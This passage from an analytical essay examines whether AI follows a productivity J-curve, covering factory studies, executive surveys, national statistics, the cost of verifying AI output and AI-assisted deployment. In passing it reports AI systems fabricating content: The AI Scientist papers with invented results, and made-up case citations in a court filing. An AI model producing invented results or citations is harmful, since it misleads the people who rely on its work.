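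The model is a reason to doubt this interpretation, because in it measured growth overtakes true growth only after hidden investment has slowed relative to the existing stock of capital. Carollo and colleagues find that investment in data centres has risen sharply and that firms are adopting AI quickly. If hidden spending rises along with visible spending, as the market-value method assumes, AI should still be making official growth look too low. Gains from older software could be arriving at the same time, but they would come from a different technology. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup probably reflects factors that were present before generative AI spread.

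Without a separate measure of hidden investment, the J-curve can fit almost any productivity figures, because a forecaster can attribute weak growth to the investment phase and strong growth to the returns that follow. To test the idea, economists would need to know how much firms are spending on retraining and redesign, whether that spending is speeding up or slowing down, and whether the firms that spend the most go on to produce more.

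## Has AI followed a J-curve so far?

The most direct test so far is *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It found that American factories using more AI were at first less productive than similar factories, but that early adopters later grew faster than other firms. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who devised the J-curve, is a co-author. The data on AI use are from 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, so they cover systems such as cameras that spot faulty parts, not today's generative AI.

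### What counted as AI

The US Census Bureau collected the data in two surveys. One covered firms' use of AI in 2017, and the researchers linked the answers to the 2012 and 2017 economic censuses to follow about 55,000 manufacturing firms. The other was a compulsory 2021 survey of about 28,500 plants. Plant managers usually filled it in, and the researchers helped write its questions about AI.

The 2021 survey defined AI as a machine-based system that learns about its environment and then makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards a goal people set. Managers reported whether they used AI in six functions, including quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting. The survey also included questions about particular technologies, such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots, because AI inside bought equipment is easy to overlook. Separate questions covered predictive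 analytics, which mostly means forecasting with ordinary statistical models.

About 65% of plants used predictive analytics, but only 23% used any AI, and AI played a part in about 8% of production. Cost was the most common obstacle, mentioned by 43% of managers, while 28% saw no use for AI in their plant and 12% lacked the expertise. Only 1% mentioned uncertainty about regulation.

The researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use. Their estimates are for an increase of one standard deviation in this index, a unit based on how much plants typically differ.

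### The early loss

Plants that use AI differ from other plants in many ways, and these differences can hide or mimic an effect of AI. In 2021, plants with more AI produced about 10% more value added (sales minus the cost of bought inputs) when the researchers controlled only for the use of other analytics. The advantage disappeared once they controlled for size and industry, since AI users tended to be bigger. In the plain estimate, which also controlled for management practices, the share of graduates, age, other technology and the stock of machinery, more AI was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity (TFP).

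These controls can't account for anything the surveys didn't measure. An unusually capable manager might use more AI and also run a better plant, which would make AI look better than it is. The researchers therefore used an "instrument", something that affects how much AI a plant uses but has no other connection with its productivity. They chose managers' answers about AI expertise. Plants whose managers did not complain of lacking it scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the index, and their output per worker was about 6% lower. If AI expertise affects productivity only through the use of AI, the gap in output must come from AI use. For a full standard deviation on the index, the loss estimated this way is about 54% of output per worker and 44% of TFP.

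A 44% loss is enormous. The researchers also estimate that profits fell by about $11 million, as much as the average plant earned. They defend the size of the loss by citing an experiment in Indian factories, where a comparable improvement in management raised TFP by about 60%. They also stress that the 44% figure applies only to the roughly 3% of plants in the sample whose use of AI depended on having the expertise. These plants were much less likely than average to be highly digitised, so they were probably badly prepared. The researchers found no significant loss where managers reported that AI was already in wide use.

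The estimate is fragile even for that 3%. Its 95% range runs from about 13% to 65%, and scaling up from 0.083 of a standard deviation to a full one also multiplies any other difference between the two groups of plants by 12. If the plants that reported no lack of expertise were 1% less productive for an unrelated reason, the method would turn this into a loss of about 11%. This could happen if managers who have never seriously considered AI don't notice that their plants lack the expertise for it, and also run less productive plants.

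The researchers checked for this problem in job shops, which make small custom orders, and in firms with a single plant. In both groups, the answer about expertise had no clear link with AI use, so it should have no link with productivity either. They found no significant link, but both estimates are too imprecise to rule out the same 6% gap, so the check is weak.

In their third method, the researchers followed the same firms over time, which removes the influence of any firm characteristic that stays constant. They assumed that no firm used AI in 2012, then compared the change in productivity by 2017 between firms that had adopted more AI and firms that had adopted less. Greater adoption was associated with a productivity loss of about 1.9%.

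The plain estimate is close to the one based on changes within firms, so it is reasonable to infer a typical early loss of 1 or 2%. But AI might not be the cause. In one comparison, plants with lower output per worker in 2019 tended to use slightly more AI in 2021. If struggling plants adopt AI to catch up, AI users will look less productive even if AI does no harm. The evidence that they do so is thin, though, and McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, conclude that earlier productivity does not predict AI use.

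### Real disruption

McElheran and her co-authors think that most of the loss they found is an adjustment cost rather than output that statisticians missed. In the instrumented estimates, plants with more AI built up an extra $2.9 million of half-finished goods, which tend to accumulate when one stage of production falls out of step with the next. They also had about 50% more industrial robots and 43% fewer workers. These figures are as fragile as the 44%, but they are what one would expect from a plant that was reorganising.

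The loss was concentrated in plants at least 25 years old, where the instrumented estimate of the loss is about 68% of TFP. Younger plants had no clear loss. In the older plants, AI seems to have displaced useful management routines, such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures and making sure everyone knew the production targets. Such routines can hold much of a factory's knowledge. At one American car plant, for example, workers wrote problems on whiteboards so that managers could fix them for everyone doing a similar job. As with factories built around line shafts, the plants most invested in their existing way of working had the most trouble changing.

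Younger firms did better in the 2012–17 data as well, and the estimates imply that those less than about 13 years old gained from AI even in that first period. Firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets lost less than others. In companies with several plants, AI use at one plant was associated with higher productivity at the others, so a company as a whole may lose less than the plant that installs the AI.

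### A short recovery

Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster from 2017 to 2021. The gains over the four years were about 0.8% in employment, 0.5% in revenue and 0.3% in output per worker. The table compares the gain in output per worker with the early losses.

| Method | Data | Measure | Effect of one standard deviation more AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison with controls | Plants, 2021 | TFP | −1.33% |
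| Instrument | Plants, 2021 (applies to about 3% of them) | TFP | −44% |
| Changes within firms | Firms, 2012–17 | TFP | −1.9% |
| Later growth | Surviving firms, 2017–21 | Output per worker | +0.34% |

So far, the upturn in the J-curve has been small. A later gain of 0.34% would recover less than a fifth of an early loss of 1.9%, though the two figures use different measures. The study cannot show whether or when the gains will exceed the losses. The researchers report a gain of roughly 2% in output per worker for younger businesses, but their estimates imply a gain that large only for the very youngest. The implied gain is about 0.8% for a ten-year-old firm and zero for a firm about 46 years old.

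The growth figures also cover only firms that survived until 2021. If AI drove some of its users out of business, the figures overstate its benefits. One extra closure for every 200 firms would cancel the survivors' 0.47% gain in revenue, if the closed firms were of average size and nobody replaced their output. The pandemic also fell within these years, and firms with good digital systems may have coped better with it whether or not they used AI. The researchers consider the growth estimates less secure than the estimates of early losses, and probably too optimistic.

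### Two drafts of the same study

McElheran and colleagues became more cautious in their claims during 2025, although their main estimates did not change. In an April draft, they reported "causal evidence of J-curve-shaped returns". By December they described their findings as consistent with a J-curve and wrote that they were not aiming for definitive causal estimates. This more cautious wording fits the evidence better, but they still write in the December draft's conclusion that early adoption "robustly causes" losses in the short run.

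The instrumental-variable estimate of the TFP loss is about 60 percentage points in the April draft and 44% in the December draft. Both figures come from the same coefficient, a fall of 0.587 in the natural logarithm of TFP. Since e^−0.587 is about 0.56, the correct loss is 44%.

The share of older plants' losses that the researchers attribute to abandoned management routines rose from about a third in April to about half in December. The April figure is better here. For December, they divided a 32% loss by a 68% loss, but successive percentage losses multiply rather than add, so this division doesn't give the routines' share. In logarithms, which do add, the abandoned routines account for 0.40 of a total fall of 1.13, or 35%.

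### Generative AI in firms

The broadest evidence on generative AI comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used some form of AI, most commonly language models that generate text. But 89% of executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. A February version of the paper (Davis, Foster and colleagues, 2026) gave these figures only as "over 80%".

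*Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the survey, reports an average productivity gain of 0.29% over the three years, or about 0.1% a year. If the whole gain came from the 11% of firms that noticed an effect, they gained about 2.6% on average. Those firms reported slightly more gains than losses, so the survey shows little sign of a dip like the one in factories.

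Executives may not be able to separate AI's effect on sales from everything else that happened over three years, and many would probably call a very small effect "none". Some employees also use AI without telling their managers. But it is unlikely that so many executives missed a large change.

Light use probably explains much of the result. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a parallel survey of about 3,000 American employees found an average of 1.8 hours, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. If AI made those 1.8 hours 25% more productive, output per worker would rise by about 1.1%. The reported gain was smaller, at 0.29%, perhaps because AI saves less time than this assumes or because the time saved has not yet led to more sales.

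The second possibility would help reconcile the survey with studies of particular jobs. Yotzov and colleagues cite research that found large gains among customer-support staff at a software company and in an experiment with writing tasks. They also cite a study of Danish workplaces by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment as of 2024. A support agent who answers questions faster does not automatically raise the company's sales, because the number of customers with questions stays the same. The company gains only if it serves more customers, employs fewer agents or gives the agents other useful work.

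Executives expected AI to raise productivity more over the next three years, by an average of 1.4% across the four countries and about 2.25% in the United States. The American figure is roughly 0.75% a year, which would matter nationally but is far from explosive growth. American employees expected only 0.9% over the same three years. AI has improved since the survey, so both groups might now give higher figures, but these are forecasts and not evidence that an upswing has begun.

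Companies' public statements about AI have become more optimistic. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity improvements with investors. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI*, expects businesses to be eager to announce that their AI investments are paying off. Companies are therefore likely to announce larger gains than they have achieved so far.

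### The national figures

American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), which summarises the official release of 5 November. Newsroom America reported a first estimate of 1.4% for the previous quarter. Quarterly figures swing this much partly because they are annualised, meaning that one quarter's growth is projected over a full year. Output per hour actually rose by about 0.9% in the third quarter.

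Productivity growth over the year to the third quarter is more informative. It was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This is almost the same as the average since mid-2022, so growth did not visibly accelerate in a year when AI improved quickly and more firms adopted it.

The 2.1% figure also weakens Brynjolfsson's case that the harvest phase has begun, which rests largely on his estimate of 2.7% productivity growth in 2025. It is closer to the growth the United States already had before most firms used generative AI. A single slower year does not refute him, however, because growth need not speed up every year during a harvest phase.

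Carollo and colleagues, in their Federal Reserve staff paper of November 2026, date most of the pickup in productivity growth to before the current wave of AI. On Syverson's figures, faster growth began in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Firms then took time to adopt such tools, so AI can't have started the pickup. It could still be contributing now, if whatever started the pickup has faded and AI has taken its place. Carollo and colleagues consider AI's effect on national productivity small so far, but they think it will probably become large and long-lasting.

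Productivity can also rise because firms work their existing staff and machines harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version of TFP, developed by the economist John Fernald, that tries to remove this effect. Nobody can directly observe how hard people and machines are working, so the method infers this from changes in hours per worker, because firms short of capacity tend to lengthen the working week and demand more effort at the same time.

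Suppose, for example, that output per hour grows by 2.5%, with 0.8 points coming from extra equipment and 1 point from harder use of workers and machines. Ordinary TFP then grows by 1.7%, but TFP adjusted for that harder use grows by only 0.7%. Better technology and organisation can account for at most that 0.7%, and AI is only one possible source of it.

International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) describes Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the recent improvement to higher investment and heavier use of equipment and labour. This is a serious problem for the harvest explanation, because a J-curve harvest would show up in adjusted TFP, which excludes gains from visible equipment and harder work. Some of the equipment is in AI data centres, so AI may be raising output per hour through investment, but that is different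 from firms learning to use AI well.

The most encouraging figures come from the information sector, which includes software, publishing and telecommunications. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that since generative AI arrived, productivity there has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Programmers and writers were among the first heavy users of AI, so one would expect early gains there. But the sector also includes companies that sell AI, and Carollo and colleagues find that AI model developers already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. As with computers in the 1990s, some of the gain may come from making the technology rather than using it. Figures for information companies that don't sell AI would help separate the two.

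### Why the effect might be missing

AI has so far had little measurable effect on productivity at most firms. One explanation is that firms are making unmeasured investments, as the J-curve model describes. Another is that AI helps with some tasks but does little for a firm's total output. Firms may also use AI too little for any effect to be measurable.

Too little time has passed since ChatGPT's release to tell which of these explanations is right. Nicholas Bloom, a co-author of the executive survey, told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai in July 2026 that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet had almost no effect on the economy in their first five years. AI's slow start is therefore no reason to dismiss it, though technologies that failed also started slowly.

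| Observation | If firms are making hidden investments | If AI does little for total output | If firms use AI too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time spent on redesign and training | High and rising | Falls as firms lose interest | Low |
| Productivity of heavy users compared with similar firms | Lower at first, higher later | About the same, even after years | Already higher |
| National productivity as use grows | Weak at first, strong later | Hardly changes | Rises in step with hours of use |

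Surveys could fairly easily measure the time firms spend on redesign and training, and the amount needed to distort the national figures is not implausibly large. If workers' contribution to output matches their 70% share of income, firms would have to move an extra 0.7% or so of all working time from production to reorganisation each year for hidden investment to take half a percentage point off measured annual growth. In a 40-hour week, that is about a quarter of an hour per worker in the first year, half an hour in the second and so on. If surveys found that most firms spent only a few minutes per worker a week on such work, the J-curve effect could not be lowering measured growth by much.

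Researchers comparing heavy users of AI with similar firms would need to follow companies from before they adopted it and include the ones that later closed. A large company could produce better evidence by introducing AI in its branches in a random order. The branches still waiting would show what would have happened without it. The experiment would have to run for several years, because researchers could mistake an early dip for a permanent failure if it ended too soon.

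For now, light use is the explanation with the most direct support, since both executives and employees report it, and it is the easiest to test as use grows. If employees went from 1.8 to 10 hours of AI use a week over three years, and AI made those hours 25% more productive, output per worker would rise by about 5%, or 1.7% a year, which would be hard to miss in the national figures. If use grew that much and productivity did not respond, light use could no longer explain the lack of gains.

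## Which differences between AI and earlier technologies affect the lag?

Light use of AI could turn into heavy use within a few years or over several decades. Historical analogies help predict the timing only if they specify which property AI shares with the older technology. *AI is (not) the new*, a paper on such analogies, finds that they usually don't. The table compares AI with electric motors and computers on eight features and gives the likely effect of each feature on the two lags.

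| Feature of AI | Electric motors | Computers | Adoption lag | Productivity lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on existing networks and devices | Needed wiring and a power supply | Needed new machines | Shorter | Little change |
| Costs little to start | Expensive | Expensive at first | Shorter | Little change |
| Takes instructions in ordinary language | Needed engineers | Needed programmers or trained users | Shorter | Slightly shorter |
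| Improves without new equipment | Needed new motors | Needed new machines every few years | Shorter | Could go either way |
| Makes unpredictable errors | Breakdowns were obvious | Mostly repeated the same steps exactly | Longer in high-stakes work | Longer |
| Produces output that is costly to check | Little to check | Less to check | Little change | Longer |
| Raises questions of liability | Mainly fire and injury | Fewer, since people made most decisions | Longer in regulated work | Longer |
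| Needs data centres and power | Needed power stations | Needed less power | Longer if capacity runs short | Little change |

### Why AI is quick to adopt

A firm can start using AI on the computers it already has, whereas a factory owner who wanted electric motors had to buy them, wire the building and find a supply of power. Rinehart (2026) says in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee that American manufacturers did not complete the switch from steam until the 1940s.

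Still, software can spread slowly too. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) notes that Amazon was using machine learning to forecast demand by 2009, but that such systems began to spread beyond the large internet companies only in about 2018. The early users were mostly firms that had been digital from the start and had little to reorganise.

Low starting costs also shorten the adoption lag but do little to shorten the productivity lag. *Position* (2026) argues that adopting AI does not guarantee a productivity boost, because the gains depend on workers and their organisations rather than on the budget for AI access.

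Being able to instruct AI in ordinary language helps more, because it reduces the training people need. Before ChatGPT, people reached OpenAI's models through their own programs or a specialist website. But using AI well still takes practice. Alex Imas cites a survey in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in which only 36% of workers felt properly trained to use it.

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) collected about 14,000 responses from American workers between August 2025 and May 2026. They asked each worker which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which they used generative AI for. In four-fifths of occupations, more than 20% of workers used it, but no task had a usage rate above 70%. The task explained only 11% of the variation in who used AI. The task and the individual worker together explained 44%, so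 people doing much the same work differ a great deal in whether they use it.

Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. This difference is modest, since the average worker did 4.7 tasks, and it may be only because early users are keener on AI. Bick and colleagues suggest that people make a one-off effort to learn what AI is good for and then apply it more widely. If so, workers should use AI for more tasks as they gain experience, even if the models don't improve.

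Automatic upgrades remove one reason to delay adopting AI. Falling computer prices encouraged firms to wait before buying, but a firm with an AI subscription usually gets the next model without replacing anything. A new model may behave differently on work the firm has already tested, though, and the firm then has to retest that work.

### Data centres and power

Firms can avoid buying equipment only because AI companies and their suppliers buy it for them. Baily and colleagues cite forecasts that data centres will use 6.7–12% of American electricity in 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023. If supply falls behind demand, AI companies will have to raise prices or ration access. This would matter most for AI agents, which use a lot of computing power to carry out long tasks by themselves. Early factories also had to wait for cheap power, but a data centre can serve customers thousands of miles away,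 so local shortages are less of an obstacle.

Building too much is also a risk. After the telecommunications boom of the 1990s, only about 10% of the long-distance optical fibres in Europe and North America carried any signals, and only 10% of the wavelengths in those fibres were in use, so about 1% of potential capacity was used. A similar bust in AI would make new projects hard to finance, but it would also leave a lot of cheap computing power for later users. It could therefore lengthen or shorten the adoption lag.

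### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

Baily, Byrne, Kane and Soto distinguish three classes of invention. Some, such as the light bulb, raise output per hour once, while others, such as the dynamo, raise it repeatedly. The third class, which they call an "invention of a method of invention", includes the microscope and makes research more efficient, so new ideas of all kinds arrive faster.

Suppose a technology like the light bulb raises output per hour by 5% over ten years. Growth is about half a percentage point a year higher for that decade and then returns to normal. Now suppose a technology like the microscope raises growth by half a point a year indefinitely. Output per hour would also be about 5% higher after ten years, so the two would look the same in the first decade's statistics, but after fifty years it would be 28% higher.

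The case that generative AI is a dynamo rests on the usual three criteria for a general-purpose technology. For the microscope, Baily and colleagues list four ways in which AI can help researchers:

- Observation: it can repair flawed images and fill gaps in data.
- Analysis: it can find patterns in large amounts of text.
- Organisation: "digital twins", or software replicas of physical systems, can replace some laboratory work.
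- Communication: it can draft grant applications and literature reviews.

These uses are plausible, but the evidence that they speed up research as a whole is weaker. Baily and colleagues report a rise in AI patents, which shows that people are inventing more AI but not that AI is helping them invent other things. They also report that scientists account for 7.1 times as many requests to Anthropic's Claude as their share of employment would suggest. Anthropic's researchers inferred this figure from the text of conversations, and Bick and colleagues find that such methods often assign requests to the wrong kind of work because they lack data on the user's occupation. Only 0.9% of the requests concerned tasks that Baily and colleagues class as scientific discovery.

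An early version of their paper cited a study in which AI greatly accelerated the discovery of new materials. They removed the citation after the study author's institution questioned whether the work was genuine.

They also discuss The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that could generate a research paper for about $15. Outside evaluators found that 5 of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors and that some of its papers contained invented results. AI has improved greatly since then, so the evaluation is a poor guide to what AI can now do in research. The newsletter Latent Space reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. However, a high test score doesn't show how quickly discoveries will raise output per hour.

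The 2025 paper calls the effect of a general-purpose technology "inherently slow" because firms have to make complementary investments. In its example, computing, the main advances were in place by the late 1940s, and the productivity surge came some fifty years later. A microscope might take even longer to affect the economy, because someone has to turn each discovery made with it into a product before firms can adopt it.

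The 2026 versions have stronger evidence of adoption. The share of firms using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau, had risen from 9% to 17%, and the share of job advertisements mentioning AI skills had risen from about 4% to 7%. The view of timing changed less. In the spring 2026 article, Baily and colleagues dropped the phrase "inherently slow" but kept the example of computing, and added that firms might not make the organisational changes at all. An abstract they posted in June still describes the time frame as "lengthy". The abstract of the published conference paper doesn't mention timing, but this is weak evidence of a change of mind because a short abstract leaves out many things.

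### Frey's bottleneck

Baily and colleagues leave open whether AI saves researchers time on writing once they have reviewed and edited its drafts. The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey thinks the same question applies to most professional work. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he argues that computers dependably sped up calculation and the search for information. A spreadsheet could contain a person's mistake, but it did not make up results. AI produces the writing, code or analysis itself, and its errors can look convincing.

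When someone is accountable for the result, AI output is a draft that an expert has to check. Frey calls this checking the "verification tax". The net gain is the time AI saves in producing the draft minus the time people spend checking it.

AI's errors are also hard to anticipate, and a reviewer who can't predict where they will be has to check everything. In the World Economic Forum interview *An Oxford professor on AI's potential for humanity* (2026), Frey recalls that amateurs beat the best Go programs by steering them into positions not covered in training.

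Frey cites a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers by about 14%, in standardised work where people could easily judge the answers. But in a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, AI tools made experienced programmers about 19% slower, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting and correcting. Frey also notes that American productivity, adjusted for how hard people and machines were working, grew by only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025. Light use of AI would produce the same figure, so it is weak evidence about the effect of checking AI's work.

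The study of programmers used tools from early 2025, so it was already out of date when Frey's article appeared in May 2026. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 but could not get a reliable estimate, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the results understate its benefits. METR nevertheless concluded in a February 2026 progress report that newer models make developers meaningfully faster.

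Current AI systems still make enough mistakes that checking their work matters. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, and took about 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

An invented example shows what follows from a score like this. Suppose a task takes a worker 60 minutes by hand. With AI, the worker spends 5 minutes giving instructions and 20 minutes checking the result, and redoes the task by hand if it is wrong. If the AI system succeeds 72.6% of the time, the average is:

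5 + 20 + (0.274 × 60) = 41 minutes

The worker's average time falls by almost a third. If checking takes 45 minutes, the average rises to 66 minutes and the worker is better off without AI. Even a perfect system would save only 10 minutes if the worker still spent 45 minutes checking.

But firms don't have to check everything forever. If the worker costs $60 an hour, a 20-minute check costs $20. With an error rate of 27.4%, the check is worth doing if a missed error would cost at least $73 more than redoing the task. With an error rate of 1%, that threshold rises to $2,000. Better models therefore reduce the verification tax in ordinary office work, if firms know the error rate. The tax will last longer in medicine or law, where one mistake can cost far more.

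Patterns of use partly fit this. Bick and colleagues compared actual use of AI for each task with the use they would expect from a score of how much AI could help. Only 5% of workers who prescribe medical treatments used AI to do so, compared with an expected 26%. For checking documents for accuracy or compliance, the figures were 8% and 28%. Bick and colleagues think regulation, privacy and liability may be responsible. Yet 50% of people who do legal research used AI for it, compared with an expected 28%, although lawyers are accountable for their work. One explanation is that a lawyer can look up a cited case fairly quickly, though they may not always do so. Frey describes a court filing by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell in which opposing counsel, not the firm's own reviewers, found citations that AI had made up.

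### A delay or a ceiling?

Frey proposes building "verification infrastructure", such as audit trails, professional standards and insurance. On this view, the need for checking delays productivity gains much as the wait for new factories did. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) similarly argues that AI agents make work easier to assemble without making the result equally easier to defend. Where checking is hard only because good tools don't exist yet, the problem should shrink as the tools improve. Programmers already have automatic tests, and software can check a formal mathematical proof line by line.

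Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect verification to be a more lasting constraint. In their model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. It could widen further if firms hire fewer junior staff, because fewer people would then become expert checkers.

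Using AI to check AI would relieve the constraint, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may share blind spots. Suppose one system makes errors in 5% of cases and a second system checks its work. If the two fail independently and the checker misses 5% of the errors, 0.25% of cases end in an undetected error. If the checker misses half of the errors because of shared blind spots, and 5% of the rest, the figure is about 2.6%, roughly ten times as high.

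Catalini and colleagues also predict that competition will push firms to use AI work they have not checked. Measured output would then rise early while hidden errors built up, so official figures would look too good at first, the reverse of a productivity J-curve. Frey's bottleneck would delay the measured gains only if firms did the checking.

Checking work may be a particular problem in science. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to rely on it has to reconstruct the reasoning. AI that makes papers easier to write could therefore slow research down unless it also makes them easier to check.

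Frey gives good reasons to expect a longer productivity lag in work for which someone is accountable. The prediction that AI's gains will be smaller than the computer era's is much less certain, because it depends on AI's error rates and the cost of checking its output, which are changing quickly. Computers also had large hidden costs in training and redesign.

### A tool or a workforce?

Some writers think AI agents are more like additional workers than like equipment such as electric motors and computers. Catalini and colleagues criticise economic models that treat AI as a "bicycle for the mind", a tool that always needs a person's judgement, because agents increasingly plan and act for themselves. After extensive early testing, Latent Space described GPT-6 Astra as one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers".

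If that is right, the decades that factories took to rebuild are the wrong precedent. A firm can usually put a new employee into an existing job without reorganising, and the employee becomes useful within weeks or months. The limits would be how many AI workers the data centres can run and how many the firm can supervise. The verification tax also looks less unusual, since firms already check the work of junior staff, so the important question is whether AI needs more checking than a person would.

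The choice of comparison also affects how to read productivity statistics. Suppose a country gains the equivalent of 10% more workers, with the same buildings and machines, and labour's share of income is 70%. Output rises by about 7%. If the new workers are people, output per hour falls by about 3%, because hours have risen by 10%. If they are AI systems, statisticians still count only human hours, so output per hour rises by about 7%. AI could therefore raise measured labour productivity quickly even if firms did not change how they work.

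Extra workers can also delay reorganisation. The American productivity surge of the 1920s came after immigration had fallen and labour had become expensive, though it had other causes too. Plentiful AI labour might let firms keep old procedures that they would otherwise have to redesign.

The workforce comparison also has limits. An AI system can't lose a professional licence or be sued for negligence, so the people and firms that use it are responsible for its mistakes. Its abilities are also more uneven than those of most employees. The comparison fits better when a firm can hand over a whole job and judge it by the result. An agent that receives a bug report and returns code that passes the firm's tests is a lot like a contractor. If an agent drafts loan decisions that a bank officer has to review one by one, the work can go only as fast as the officer reviews it, and the history of tools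 is the better guide.

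## Can AI shorten the lag by helping with its own deployment?

Engineers, toolmakers and managers had to redesign factories around the electric motor, and at first few of them knew how. Companies that bought computers in the 1980s likewise needed programmers, consultants and trainers. If much of the historical delay was time that scarce skilled people spent on such work, and AI can do the work instead, AI should pay off faster than earlier technologies did. AI-assisted deployment means using AI for part of the work of fitting AI into organisations, such as writing integrations, redesigning processes and training staff.

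An article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, quoted at length in the German newsletter post *KI ist anders*, distinguishes two things a firm must do to adopt a technology: pay for access and use, and adjust its organisation. Access to AI has become far cheaper, with the price of running a model as good as GPT-4 falling about a thousandfold in roughly two years. Organisational adjustment is usually slower, so AI would have to speed up that adjustment to shorten the lag.

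### The drop-in worker

The argument's best-known phrase is "drop-in remote worker", which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents or talked to the team. He thought that to become a real colleague, a model would have to absorb that background, work on a project for weeks instead of minutes, and use a computer as people do. A firm could then give it a job without first rebuilding the firm's systems.

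Aschenbrenner therefore expected a "sonic boom". Weaker models need a lot of tedious integration work, which might take longer than the improvement from chatbots to drop-in workers. Companies would still be installing the weaker models when the better one arrived, so the economic effect would come in a jump. If he is right, today's weak productivity figures are a poor guide to the next few years. Some of the know-how that firms are now building would also be obsolete before it raised productivity, so they would get the dip in the J-curve without the later gains. A manager who believes this has a good reason to wait, as buyers of computers did while prices were falling.

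AI agents now work on long projects and use computers, though GPT-6 Astra still fails more than a quarter of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. It is less clear how well they can learn a particular company's practices.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for models that can't yet do most work. He argues that an AI system with human abilities would be easier for a company to bring in than a person, because it could read the company's messages and files in minutes and pick up whatever the company's other AI workers had learned. Hiring people is also risky because employers struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones, whereas a firm can start another copy of a model it has already tested. Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who says that skilled, enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately and expects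 future AI to do the same.

The comparison with immigrants works well for existing jobs that anyone may do. It is weaker where the law restricts who may do a job, since a foreign surgeon can spend years requalifying. Byrnes is also describing AI that doesn't exist yet. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, he treats such AI as closer to labour than to capital because it could found and run companies by itself, but he says the language models of 2025 would "crash and burn" if they tried.

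*The real AI deploys itself* makes the argument most fully. Businesses struggle to integrate AI, their leaders distrust it and regulators restrict it. Enough expert labour can already reduce all of these obstacles, but such labour is scarce. AI as good as the best people could supply any amount of it, including consultants to plan the changes, salespeople to reassure nervous managers and lobbyists to fight restrictions. AI companies might offer free consulting and a free month's trial of an AI workforce.

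The pseudonymous blogger theahura argues in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that if AI creates new kinds of work, including managing other AI systems, AI could do that work too.

These arguments are persuasive if, as they assume, AI can do everything relevant at least as well as an expert. *The real AI deploys itself* grants that the usual obstacles will matter for less capable AI for the foreseeable future. But the arguments don't show what happens when AI can do some parts of a deployment well and other parts badly.

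### Seven tasks

In May 2026 OpenAI set up a separate business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, staffed by people who help customers deploy its models. The company would start with more than $4 billion and about 150 engineers and deployment specialists, who would join through the purchase of Tomoro, a consulting firm (OpenAI 2026). A typical project begins with a study of where AI would help the customer most. The customer's managers and staff then help choose a few workflows, and the engineers work inside the organisation to design, build, test and launch a system that uses its data and tools.

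The table divides this work into seven tasks. Its entries are judgements about what current agents can plausibly do, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

| Task | What AI agents can contribute | What still takes people or time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding uses | Suggest uses after reading a firm's documents | Deciding which problems are worth solving |
| Connecting data and software | Write most of the code | Access rights and old systems that nobody documented |
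| Redesigning work | Draft new procedures | Deciding who does what, and who loses a job |
| Training staff | Tutor each employee individually | The employees' own hours |
| Testing | Write and run tests | Agreeing how many errors are acceptable |
| Winning approval | Draft applications and organise evidence | Trials and official decisions |
| Replacing equipment | Help with design and ordering | Manufacture and installation |

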